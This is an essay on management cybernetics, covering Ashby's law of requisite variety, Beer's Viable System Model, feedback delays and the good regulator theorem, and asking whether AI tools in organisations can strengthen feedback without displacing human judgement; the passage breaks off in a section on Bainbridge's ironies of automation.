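# Can AI strengthen an organisation's feedback without displacing human judgement?

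## Feedback, variety and what it means to displace judgement

Management cybernetics is the study of organisations as systems that steer themselves by feedback. Stafford Beer, who ran production control at a British steelworks before becoming a consultant, founded it in the 1950s on the work of Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby. Wiener, an American mathematician, named cybernetics in the 1940s and developed a mathematical theory of feedback. Ashby, an English psychiatrist, provided the measure of complexity on which Beer based the rest of his work. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes cybernetics as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine".

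Beer wanted machines to alert the people in charge to trouble while they could still do something about it. AI systems now do much of this by reading reports, sorting complaints and raising alarms. They can also recommend a response or carry it out, and at some point the person who receives the signal may have nothing left to decide. Whether an organisation can improve its feedback without losing human judgement depends partly on how feedback works, which Beer's generation understood well, and partly on what counts as losing judgement, which needs a definition.

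In a feedback loop, someone measures the results of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next action. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, Espejo (2022) describes a loop he helped design for Chile's state-owned factories in the early 1970s. Engineers charted the flow of materials through a plant and agreed on a few indicators of performance with its managers and workers. The plant sent in its figures by telex, and a computer tested them for significant changes. When it found one, an exception report went to whoever had to decide. This is called management by exception, because managers look only at the unusual cases.

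Suppose the plant has a target of 1,000 tonnes a week and produces 900. The manager reads the report, finds that a supplier is late, and brings in material from elsewhere. Next week's figure shows the effect, which closes the feedback loop. If the manager has no say over purchasing, the same report changes nothing, however quickly it arrives.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply cybernetics to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little direction in between. They write the correction as $u = K(r - y)$, where $r$ is the target, $y$ is the actual output and $K$ is the gain, or the size of the correction per unit of error. With a gain of 1.5, a shortfall of 100 tonnes produces a correction of 150 tonnes. This is negative feedback because it counteracts the deviation, whereas positive feedback enlarges it. Schwaninger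 and Ott (2023), in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, describe positive feedback in a firm that cuts staff during a recession. Those who stay take on more work, stress drives some of them out, and the rest then have even more to do.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A manager who receives every report may still have too few ways of responding. Ashby's law quantifies this shortage. In the law, variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, and a regulator is whatever acts to keep an outcome within acceptable limits, whether a person, team, rule or machine.

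Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table. One player, D, represents the disturbances and picks a row. The other player, R, is the regulator, who sees the row and then picks a column as the response. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. If no outcome occurs twice in the same column, the same response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, so R can produce any one outcome for at most as many disturbances as there are columns. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, each outcome covers at most 3 disturbances, so R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12/3 = 4.

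Suppose, for example, that a furnace can start the shift at any of twelve temperatures, one degree apart and numbered 1 to 12, and that its heater has three settings, which add 0, 1 or 2 degrees. A perfect operator brings each starting temperature to the nearest multiple of three at or above it, so the furnace ends the shift at 3, 6, 9 or 12. No way of choosing among the three settings can reduce the number of possible final temperatures below four. A fourth setting that adds 3 degrees would allow the operator to reduce it to three.

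Ashby preferred to measure variety by logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

$V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes. For the furnace, $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits minus $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits leaves 2 bits, which is again four outcomes. Ashby's slogan "only variety can destroy variety" means that if the disturbances stay the same, the minimum variety of outcomes falls only when the regulator gains responses.

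The condition about columns matters more than most restatements of the law suggest. Wang and colleagues, for instance, state without qualification that complete control needs at least as much variety in the regulator as in the environment. But Ashby's own book has a table with five disturbances and only four responses in which R can force the outcome *a* every time, because every row contains an *a*. Some responses in that table turn several disturbances into the same result without any further effort. When an outcome can occur up to $k$ times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls to $V_D - \log k - V_R$. With $k = 2$, the twelve disturbances and three responses can leave as few as two outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica, calls this passive reduction buffering. A warehouse full of spare parts is a buffer because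 work can continue as normal through many different supply failures without anyone having to respond to them.

Enough variety does not guarantee success either. In the same table, R cannot secure the target *c*, even with four responses to choose from. The law gives the minimum variety needed, but meeting that minimum does not ensure that the responses are the right ones.

Ashby remarked that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, so no invention can overturn it. A new machine can only add responses or change the table. Some of Beer's readers therefore thought the law was empty. In *The Viable System Model*, his retrospect on the five functions he believed an organisation needs to survive, Beer (1989) retorted that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong" and asked why managers constantly act as if the law were false.

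That is a fair answer to the charge of emptiness, but variety is hard to count because it depends on the observer. Schwaninger and Ott give the example of a light bulb. Someone reading a book distinguishes two states, on and off, while an electrician distinguishes at least three, since a bulb that is off may be intact or broken. A factory has no official list of its possible disturbances, so anyone who says that a manager lacks requisite variety has already decided which differences between cases to count. Someone who counts differently may apply the same inequality and reach the opposite conclusion.

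### Attenuators and amplifiers

Markets and workforces produce far more variety than any manager can match. Beer drew two remedies from Ashby's law. The organisation can attenuate that variety or amplify the manager's own, and it usually must do both.

An attenuator is anything that reduces the variety reaching a manager, such as a summary, a filter or a threshold. Schwaninger and Ott count the possible designs of a catering business along eleven dimensions (products, price level, sales channels, region and so on) with about four options each, which gives $4^{11}$, or 4,194,304 designs. Fixing four of the dimensions at a single option leaves 16,384, a 256-fold reduction. They credit Beer with a more elegant attenuator, for a factory that draws clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. Inspectors can pursue its violations indefinitely. If the factory must instead draw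 its water downstream of its own discharge, it will keep the water clean in its own interest, and most of the violations inspectors had to watch for never arise. Achterbergh and Vriens find the same idea in the work of the Dutch organisation theorist de Sitter, who looked for organisational structures that attenuate disturbances and also enlarge the capacity to regulate.

Every attenuator discards information. An engineer who decides that only falls in output of 10 per cent or more should be reported has judged in advance that the manager doesn't need to hear about a fall of 7 per cent. Espejo treats the arrangement of attenuators and amplifiers as a way of balancing power between a government and its companies. Even a single threshold shows why, because whoever sets it decides what the manager learns.

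A variety amplifier increases the range of situations a manager can respond to. Delegation is one example, because ten foremen with discretion over their own lines can make ten different adjustments in a morning while the manager makes one. Beer was scornful of orders that only look like amplification. An instruction to cut all stocks by 10 per cent reaches every storeroom, but it is a single response that ignores what each storeroom holds.

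A feedback amplifier makes a weak or buried signal strong enough to reach a person who can act on it. It is easy to confuse with a variety amplifier, since both "help the manager cope" and the same software may provide both. Schwaninger and Ott, for example, list better market intelligence and a larger sales force together as ways for a company to amplify its variety, although the first changes the information the company receives and the second changes what it can do.

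Two examples from the founders illustrate the difference. Ashby set his readers an exercise about a general whose ten signallers each take down 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they take down 576,000 bits of intelligence a day. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, which is 360,000 bits. Doubling the number of signallers would not increase the amount he can dictate. Beer, arguing with Ashby, used psychiatry as his example. Doctors had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the fine distinctions between names were lost when they managed the illness.

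Suppose an AI system reads ten thousand customer complaints and shows a manager three reports of a failing brake. It has attenuated the complaints and amplified the signal. Whether this helps depends on what the manager can do in response. A manager who can halt the line, change the supplier or recall the cars may have lacked only this information, and gains a great deal. Ashby's law covers this case as well, because a regulator can do no more than its channel of communication allows. A hundred possible moves are of little use to somebody who learns one number a week. If the manager can only forward the complaint, the brake goes on failing. If the AI system can stop the line by itself, it has become a variety amplifier too, and the question of who is judging becomes serious.

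### When stronger feedback makes things worse

It is tempting to suppose that an organisation which corrects itself harder will correct itself faster. That depends on how old the information is.

Go back to the plant that is 100 tonnes short, with a gain of 1.5, and let each correction change the level of output for good. The manager responds to this week's error by adding 150 tonnes, overshoots by 50, takes off 75, and ends 25 short. Each error is minus one half of the one before:

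$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 1.5\,e_t = -0.5\,e_t$$

The correction is too strong every time, and the error shrinks all the same. Now let the report arrive a week late, so that the manager corrects by 1.5 times the *previous* week's error:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 1.5\,e_{t-1}$$

The manager, gain and target are unchanged. The table shows the shortfall in tonnes (negative values mean overproduction) for a plant that was on target until week 0. It also shows a gentler correction for comparison.

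| Week | Gain 1.5, current error | Gain 1.5, previous week's error | Gain 0.5, previous week's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | −50 | 50 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −200 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | −125 | −25 |
| 5 | −3.1 | 175 | −25 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 362.5 | −12.5 |

With the late report, the swings grow by a factor of about 1.22 a week ($\sqrt{1.5}$) because the manager keeps correcting for a shortage that has already become a glut. The swings would grow without limit, except that a real plant would run out of capacity. With current information, any gain between 0 and 2 reduces the error. A one-week delay narrows that range to between 0 and 1, which still includes the weaker correction.

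Real delays are like this. Espejo recalls that the Chilean figures took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". Beer thought society as a whole was "short of damping mechanisms to prevent uncontrollable oscillations".

A feedback amplifier can make this problem worse without anyone intending it. If people react in proportion to how loud an alarm is, a louder alarm raises the gain, meaning that they respond more strongly to the same error. When feedback arrives late, the amplifier should reduce the delay before it strengthens the signal.

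It is better still to act before an error occurs. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes, and uses a cow as an example. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, but ordinarily nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body warms up before the blood temperature drops. Error control always leaves some variation in the outcome, because it needs an error to respond to, whereas control by causes can in principle leave none. Early warning is appealing for this reason, but acting on a cause means acting on a forecast, which is seldom wrong for the cow but often wrong in organisations.

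### Whether a good regulator must be a model

Conant and Ashby's proof does not show that anything which controls a system well must in some sense understand it. People have drawn this and other large conclusions from the paper, which owes its fame to its title. The proof therefore gives a manager no reason to trust that an AI system with a good record knows the factory.

Events $S$ in the system and events $R$ in the regulator jointly determine the outcomes $Z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal when it makes the entropy of $Z$ as small as possible, which roughly means that the outcomes are as predictable as they can be. They prove that the *simplest* optimal regulator is one whose actions are a function of the system's state, $h: S \to R$. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting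 towards the likelier of the two, so it would not be optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It may as well always take the same action in that state, and this gives the function $h$, which they call a model.

Conant and Ashby add a qualification missing from their title, that some optimal regulators are not models, but they regard those as needlessly complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, calls their title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that the proof tacitly assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would qualify as a model without reconstructing the system's workings inside itself.

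Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator would need a real model of the system. The regulator must receive information before it is given one of many possible problems to solve, and it must keep as little of that information as it can. If the possible problems are varied enough, the minimum it must keep is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. A plant manager who does not know whether the next crisis will be a strike or a burst boiler is in roughly this position, unlike a program that checks one index against one threshold.

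Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They start with a "good set" of acceptable states, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C. Something is a good regulator if there is some range of conditions within the good set that it and its surroundings never leave once they are there. They prove, without extra assumptions, that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which works just by being there and has only one internal state, so the "belief" an observer may ascribe to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that a regulator's model of its surroundings may be trivial, and that it belongs as much to the observer as to the regulator.

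A second gap, which bears more directly on judgement, is that predictable outcomes need not be good ones. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that sometimes cleared them would make the outcome less certain, so the entropy-minimising regulator lets the rubbish pile up. Wentworth replied that one can always define the outcome variable so that low entropy coincides with what one wants, though he granted that the original proof would no longer hold. That is correct, so someone has to say what is wanted before the mathematics begins. In the version by Virgo and colleagues, too, an outside designer or observer specifies the good set.

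So a steady output figure shows that the AI system controlling it regulates that figure. It is poor evidence that the system has a model of the factory that would be useful in an unfamiliar crisis, and no evidence that the figure was the right one to hold steady.

### Four tests of displaced judgement

Judgement has been displaced when a person remains formally in charge but no longer changes the outcome when the machine is wrong. The definition leaves open how much work the machine does. A machine may handle nearly everything and displace nobody, and one that only "advises" may have taken over entirely. Four tests make the definition usable. Judgement stays with the person to the extent that the person:

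1. can see the case behind the signal;
2. has the time and the authority to depart from what the machine proposes;
3. does depart from it, usefully, when it is wrong;
4. sets the goals the machine serves and the thresholds at which it speaks up.

For the plant manager, seeing the case means being able to trace "index down 8 per cent" to the late supplier, by opening the plant's figures or telephoning the foreman. A manager with only the index has no basis for agreeing with it or distrusting it.

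The time available for judgement is easy to calculate. Sixty exception reports in an eight-hour shift leave eight minutes for each, with no other work done. Authority is harder to determine from an organisation chart, because a manager who can overrule the machine on paper may have to justify every decision to do so, but never a decision to follow it.

When people measure oversight by counting how often humans overrule the machine, they most often leave out usefulness. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and a manager overrules 10 of them. If the manager picks those 10 no better than chance, he or she will correct about one mistake and reverse about nine correct decisions, so the number right falls to about 82. If 8 of the 10 are the machine's errors, the number right rises to 96. The rate of overruling is 10 per cent in both cases. The usefulness test comes closest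 to the definition, but it is also the hardest to apply because it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Experimenters can arrange to know this, while most organisations find out late or never.

The test of goals and thresholds goes back to Ashby's distinction between a regulator, R, and a controller, C, who chooses the target that R must obey. If R regulates perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. A machine that takes over the regulating can therefore leave the person who sets its target with more control than before, as the owner of a thermostat has more control over the temperature than someone feeding a stove. But that holds only while the person is C. If the software also learns which changes are worth reporting, it determines which cases reach the manager, and the manager cannot overrule it on a case that never arrived. Automation bias,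 the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, also applies when the machine reports nothing, because a manager whose screen is empty has no particular reason to check.

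## The view that AI can extend management without replacing it

People who think AI can extend management usually start from the belief that, in a healthy organisation, those closest to the work decide most things and the people above them deal with what remains. On this view, a tool that lets a caseworker or a foreman settle more cases adds to human judgement, no matter how much of the work it does. The fullest version of this belief is Beer's Viable System Model.

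Beer used "viable" to mean capable of independent existence. He traced the model back to 1947, when he was an army psychologist in charge of 180 soldiers who could not read or write and whom a psychiatrist had classed as psychopathological. The soldiers enforced their own discipline by terror in the barracks, yet visitors were struck by how well the unit held together. Beer began to look for patterns that applied to both the individual soldier and the whole unit, and he continued the search in the steel industry. By 1979 he believed he had found five functions that were necessary and sufficient for any organisation to survive. These functions need not be departments, and in a small firm one person may carry out all five in a morning.

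### One organisation, five systems

Consider a housing association, a non-profit landlord, which repairs its own homes through three districts called North, East and South.

System 1 consists of the three repair services, because they do what the association exists to do. Each has a manager, a budget and its own buildings and tenants. In *A Test of the Viable System Model*, Schwaninger and Scheef (2016) describe such units as largely autonomous wholes that run the daily business.

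System 2 stops the districts from disrupting each other's work. Suppose all three use the same roofing contractor. After a storm, North books the contractor for two weeks to be safe, and East sees the diary filling up and books three. Before long every district is reserving more than it needs because the others are, even though nobody has made a mistake. A shared calendar with agreed rules on urgency stops this over-booking.

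Beer called this damping, in the engineering sense. *The viable system model and multi-scale agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong presented as an approximate reading of Beer, simulates two teams that react to each other's figures three weeks late. Each team corrected by 5 per cent more than the gap, and their swings grew 2.7-fold. When both worked from a smoothed, published schedule instead, they settled down, although the delay was the same and neither team was better at its job.

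System 3 is the operations director, who agrees targets with the districts and divides money and staff among them. A decision that is best for the association may leave one district worse off, as when two plumbers move from South to North for the winter. A district's own figures may also make its performance look better than it is, so the director inspects a sample of finished repairs or drops in at a depot. This separate channel for checking is known as 3*.

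System 4 covers the outside world and the future. At the association, this is the job of a planner, who has noticed that 900 boilers of the same age will wear out in about five years and that the government may tighten its rules on damp.

The director wants to spend this year's money on leaking roofs and the planner wants to spend it on boilers. If they cannot agree, the board decides, and so settles what kind of landlord the association is. This is the role of System 5, and Beer found it very difficult to say who belongs there. He thought President Salvador Allende was System 5 of Chile until Allende told him that it was the people. By the same reasoning, the tenants have a claim to be System 5 of the housing association.

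Beer used the model mainly for diagnosis. He observed that when an organisation lacks System 4, board members who rose from operations go back to the problems they understand, and nobody plans. He compared such an organisation to a decerebrate cat, which kicks when prodded but has no foresight or will.

### Why the centre should leave most decisions alone

Under Beer's theorem of recursion, every viable system contains another viable system and is part of a larger one. North has its own repair teams (System 1), a dispatcher who keeps their rotas from clashing (System 2), a manager who allocates the vans (System 3), a surveyor who monitors the state of the buildings (System 4), and a settled understanding of what North owes its tenants (System 5). The association is itself one unit of the city's housing system. Each level therefore needs people who can plan and choose as well as carry out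 instructions.

The argument for letting the districts settle repairs themselves comes from Ashby's law. If the districts handle 240 repairs a week and the operations director spends ten minutes on each, that takes 40 hours, the director's whole week. The decisions would also be poor, because the director, unlike the plumber, has not seen the leak. If the districts settle 95 per cent of the repairs themselves, 12 remain for the director, which take two hours.

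Espejo thinks the people in each unit should absorb most of the variety by coordinating with each other, so that managers face only a small remainder, which he calls the residual variety. His example is health care, where fewer problems reach the health service when people deal with more of them locally.

Beer wanted the units to have limited autonomy. Autonomy in his model "does not mean zero interference", and he dismissed as "poppycock" the usual promise that a company will leave a newly acquired subsidiary alone. A unit always gives up some of its choices by belonging to a larger organisation. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, take two limits from him: a wholly autonomous unit would no longer be part of the larger system, and units with no real autonomy would make that system unmanageable. In Schwaninger and Scheef's summary of the model, the centre intervenes in a unit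 only when the cohesion of the whole organisation is under threat. The rule is strict as written, but a director who wants to interfere can usually find such a threat.

### Actuality, capability and potentiality

The centre needs a measure for deciding when to step in, so that it does not have to examine every job. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer proposed three figures for any activity. Actuality is what a unit does now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if it really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing once it has developed its resources and removed constraints, within what people already know to be feasible.

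Suppose North completes 60 repairs a week, could complete 80, and could reach 100 with better vans and a second store. Beer's indices are then:

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75 \qquad \text{latency} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8 \qquad \text{performance} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.6$$

Performance is also the product of the other two indices, $0.75 \times 0.8$. Low productivity is a matter for whoever runs North day to day. Low latency means North needs investment, which is System 4's concern. Because the indices have no units, the centre can compare repairs with rent collection or telephone calls, while the detail stays with North.

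The weak point is the estimate of capability, as a few variations show.

| North's week | Actuality | Capability | Potentiality | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Staff complete more repairs | 72 | 80 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| New scheduling tool, same output | 60 | 96 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

In the last row, an AI scheduling tool has raised North's capability, but nobody has yet changed how they work. Productivity falls from 0.75 to 0.63 although the staff are doing as much as before. The fall is useful because it shows unused capacity, but it could also get the manager into trouble. A manager who expects trouble may estimate capability at 65 instead and report a productivity of 0.92.

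### How the algedonic signal protects the unit

Beer formed the word "algedonic" from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. An algedonic signal is an alarm that bypasses the normal reporting line. In Beer's design, it goes first to the unit concerned, which has a set time to fix the problem. The alarm rises to the next level only if the problem persists.

Say North's productivity usually lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and one week it drops to 0.5. A computer finds that the drop is too large to be chance and alerts North's manager, who has two weeks to fix the problem. The manager learns that two plumbers are ill and borrows one from East. Productivity recovers, so the operations director never hears of it. Had productivity still been at 0.5 after two weeks, the director would have received the alert and could have done things that the manager cannot, such as paying for agency staff. If that had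 failed too, the alert would have gone to the board.

The manager therefore judges first, with the best knowledge of the case and without a superior watching. The deadline matters as much as this head start, because without it a manager could withhold bad news indefinitely, and a director who knew this would want to see everything. Since persistent problems will reach the director anyway, the director can leave the rest to the manager.

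The drawback is delay. With two weeks at each of two levels, the board learns of a failure after four weeks, which may be acceptable for slow repairs but is far too long for a gas leak. The time limit has to vary with the danger, and whoever sets it decides how much harm a unit may do before anyone else steps in.

Several recent writers leave out the timing. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, describes Beer's signal as skipping every tier and paging the accountable executive, so that nobody can soften bad news on its way up. Fletcher and Khan count incident reports and emergency kill switches among the algedonic channels of AI development. The economist Dan Davies, as summarised in a Good Men Project review of his book on management cybernetics, wants problems to stay as far as possible at the level where they arrive, with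 channels across several levels for big shocks that require immediate change.

Davies's combination seems the most workable, and AI monitoring makes it more necessary. Software that reads every message and invoice can find many more deviations than Beer's team in Chile could from a few indicators for each plant. If the software reports every deviation to executives, they learn more and the units have less room to decide, which is the opposite of what Beer intended.

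### What AI is supposed to add

Espejo sees hierarchy as partly a stopgap. He argues that in the 1970s people lacked the technology to coordinate their actions without someone interfering in their autonomy, so both communist and capitalist organisations relied on chains of command. Networks and algorithms could now let units coordinate directly with each other and respond to individual needs instead of averages. He does not expect this to happen by itself. Executive information systems are easier to install, and they appeal to anyone who wants to strengthen what he calls the "heavy hand of executives". Espejo wrote before chatbots became widespread, and he discusses what digital technology makes possible without measuring what it has done.

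In *Introducing RACK*, Belshaw (2026) argues that organisations have always had to narrow what counts as a normal case to fit the time their staff have. Present-day AI tools can draft, summarise and cross-reference in seconds, he argues, so a caseworker who uses one can handle more of the unusual cases without escalating them.

Suppose the 12 cases a week reach the housing association's director because nobody in the districts has time to compare a tenant's medical letter with the tenancy rules and the repair history. If the tool does the comparing and caseworkers then settle half the cases, the director spends one hour on cases instead of two, and people who have met the tenants make six more decisions a week. Belshaw expects gains in the other systems too. Two people and an AI model could do coordination that used to need a roomful of staff. Scanning the environment, which organisations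 cut first when budgets tighten, would become cheap enough to keep.

AI could plausibly increase the amount of human judgement in an organisation in this way, provided that the caseworker actually judges the cases. A caseworker who approves whatever the tool drafts decides fewer cases personally, despite getting through more. The number of escalated cases falls either way, so the director cannot use it to tell whether the caseworker is exercising judgement.

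Belshaw worries more about managers using the new capability to report upwards on staff. Someone might ask whether the AI tool can flag staff who drift from the guidelines, and a couple of meetings later the flags have become a report on who did not comply. System 3 is then monitoring the units instead of coordinating them. His own software, RACK, which is still in development, works differently. A team writes down its working practices, and RACK turns them into instructions for the team's AI tools. Any compulsory instruction must include a written reason. Staff may adapt a default without permission, and RACK never reports the change to a manager.

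Belshaw's rule gives staff real authority to depart from what the machine proposes. But if 40 caseworkers have all changed the same default, it is probably a bad one, and nobody above them will find out unless they mention it. An anonymous count of changes to each default would show managers the pattern without identifying anyone.

Davies (2026), in *The most important number*, suggests that a very good language model could reduce a huge report to three points and expand a manager's cryptic remarks into a full policy document, making it both an attenuator and an amplifier. He thinks this would greatly weaken the case for hierarchy. With six people to each supervisor, for example, 216 front-line staff need 36 team leaders, 6 managers and a director, or 43 supervisors in all. If a language model let each supervisor look after 15 people, 15 team leaders and a director would be enough.

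The policy document that a language model expands from a boss's remark deserves some suspicion. The remark is a single choice, like the order to cut all stocks by 10 per cent that Beer scorned. The model supplies the rest of the detail, so staff who follow the document may be following choices that nobody in the organisation made.

Davies is unsure whether he agrees with the argument, and his main doubt is about checking. Many plans for AI-enabled firms rely on language models to produce most of the output and a knowledgeable person to approve it. Checking is faster than writing, but it drains the checker's attention, and Davies wants to know how many words of business English a manager can check in a day before their mind wanders. If the answer were 20,000, a firm whose models drafted 200,000 words a day would need ten checkers. He expects every company to convince itself that its own people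 can do better than the norm. A company might not discover this mistake for a long time, because failing judgement is harder to notice than physical exhaustion.

In *Middle management is what the other guy does*, Davies also imagines a language model, much more advanced than any current chatbot, that decides who in a company needs to see each message, how urgently, and who should know who else has received it. His gut feeling is that almost nobody would accept this. If he is right, managers regard choosing who learns what as part of their own judgement. An AI system that took over that choice would replace management, even if it never decided anything about products or staff.

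### Giving the five systems to AI agents

Engineers have also begun to apply Beer's model to AI agents. In *Viable Systems*, Kellogg (2026) complains that discussion of agents in 2025 was almost entirely about System 1, the part that does the work. Kellogg argues that agents need the other four systems too, and reports that agents with all five can work for days at a time.

In Belshaw's version, people hold the five functions and use AI to carry them out. Kellogg, whose subtitle includes the phrase "fully autonomous agent", builds coordination, planning and identity into the machine. Beer's model is compatible with both, because it specifies functions without specifying who or what performs them, and Beer himself thought it could apply to computer networks. An organisation could therefore have all five systems working well without any person in it exercising judgement. Anyone who cites Beer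 to show that AI will leave people in charge needs a further premise, at least that people must hold System 5.

Belshaw seems to accept something like this premise. In *FIELD STATION as a viable system*, he describes his small firm, where he expects AI agents to supply part of the requisite variety. He draws an alarm line directly to the function responsible for identity. In *How do you make decisions in the AI era?*, he warns that at some point "augmentation" becomes the loss of a capacity to decide, and that some organisations already let AI make their decisions and hide it.

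Telukunta and colleagues keep people in the supervising role and try to calculate how much help they need:

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

Tools such as automatic triage, summaries and tiered escalation multiply the number of kinds of situation a supervisor can respond to by a gain, $G$. The result must at least equal the number of kinds the agents produce, even at the busiest moment. If a supervisor can respond to 20 kinds of situation and the agents produce 1,000, $G$ must be at least 50. Under this proposal, each team would also run the complete oversight of its own agents, within limits that the company sets, which applies Beer's recursion to supervision.

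The inequality describes the shortage well, but it treats attenuation and amplification as interchangeable. A summary that merges 1,000 situations into 20 matches the supervisor's 20 responses in number, but it adds no new responses and may group cases that need different ones. $G$ can therefore rise while supervision gets worse.

Their other formula, $H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O)$, cannot serve as a requirement because it always holds. $H(O)$ is the variety of the oversight, $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about what the agents will do, and $H(A \mid O)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the overseers do. Even an overseer who does nothing satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero.

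### Whether anyone can test the model

Critics have long complained that the Viable System Model is too general, and some of its recent uses support them. Fletcher and Khan attribute chatbots' tendency to flatter users to a weak System 5, and their invented facts to poor communication between Systems 3 and 4. But one could also blame the flattery on System 3 for failing to enforce a rule against it, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show which explanation is right.

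Beer conceded that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, and that he might not have arrived at five functions if he had divided them differently. He still maintained that the model was falsifiable and that it had held as he and others mapped more organisations onto it. This is weak evidence when the people doing the mapping also choose the boundaries. Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published report of a failed application, but that probably reflects what consultants choose to publish more than the model's validity.

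They therefore tried to refute it with a survey. At a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, they collected 349 questionnaires, mostly from senior managers, and could use 261 of them. Forty questions measured how well developed the five functions were in each organisation. The questions on System 1, for instance, covered the units' responsibility for profit and their autonomy. Respondents also placed their organisation's culture between opposites such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, or modest and arrogant. Schwaninger and Scheef used this culture score as a stand-in for viability.

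Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 were each associated with a healthier culture, after controlling for the other functions and the firm's size and age. Their standardised coefficients ranged from 0.13 for System 4 to 0.24 for System 5. The coefficient for System 3, the central management of operations, was −0.06 overall and −0.19 among firms with fewer than 50 people. Taken alone, a strong System 3 was associated with a healthier culture (a correlation of about 0.4), but it added nothing once the other functions were included. All the variables together accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in culture. Schwaninger and Scheef also expected organisations with unevenly developed functions to do worse, but found no such effect.

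Schwaninger and Scheef concluded that their survey strongly corroborates the model, which overstates the evidence. They suggest that the result for System 3 arose because modern firms manage operations through teams and networks that the survey questions did not capture. That may be true, but the critics' complaint was that the model survives through explanations of this kind. Schwaninger and Scheef also acknowledge that the same person rated both the functions and the culture. Managers who were pleased with their firms could therefore have produced the correlation by rating everything highly. A supplementary analysis of financial results over the previous three years was inconclusive.

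A survey like this also could not show that the five functions are necessary and sufficient. All the firms in it had survived so far, and Schwaninger and Scheef counted 212 of the organisations as having no strongly developed function.

Pfiffner (2017), in *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, studied an outcome closer to survival, the occurrence of crises, and found a strong connection with a lack of viability in Beer's sense. This finding and the survey make it reasonable to use the five systems as a checklist of what tends to go wrong in organisations. Neither study examined AI. To support Belshaw's claim about the caseworker, someone would have to compare cases settled with and without the tool, and find out who had really decided them and how well.

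## The view that AI in the loop will take over judgement

People who expect AI to take over judgement can accept that a caseworker with a good tool settles more cases, but they doubt that the caseworker will keep making the decisions. None of their arguments depends on AI seeking power. The arguments come from several fields and are independent of one another, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

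### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine can only do what people have put into it, and so always remains open to their interference. His counterexample was a checkers program that chose moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and calculated which weights would have best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

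Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he feared that they would understand it too late. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, he wrote, unsaleable stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells. After 180 days the surplus is 1.8 million. If a faster machine makes the daily surplus ten times larger, the owner has only 18 days to find out before the surplus reaches the same size.

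An off switch does not solve this problem, because an owner who gets no timely information does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

The argument depends on a person having to notice the fault while it is happening, but often nobody needs to. The owner can add a rule that halts production when the warehouse is full, and the rule works as fast as the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommended this approach for failures that develop within seconds. She thought engineers should not build a process at all if they could not provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

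People then exercise their judgement in advance, when they set the limits. But they can only set limits for faults they foresee, such as a full warehouse, and a program that learns may fail in a way nobody has foreseen. Wiener's argument would be much weaker if organisations with very fast systems regularly caught unforeseen faults before they did serious damage.

### The work that automation leaves to people

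Bainbridge wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can, and leave operators the tasks that are too difficult to automate. The operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

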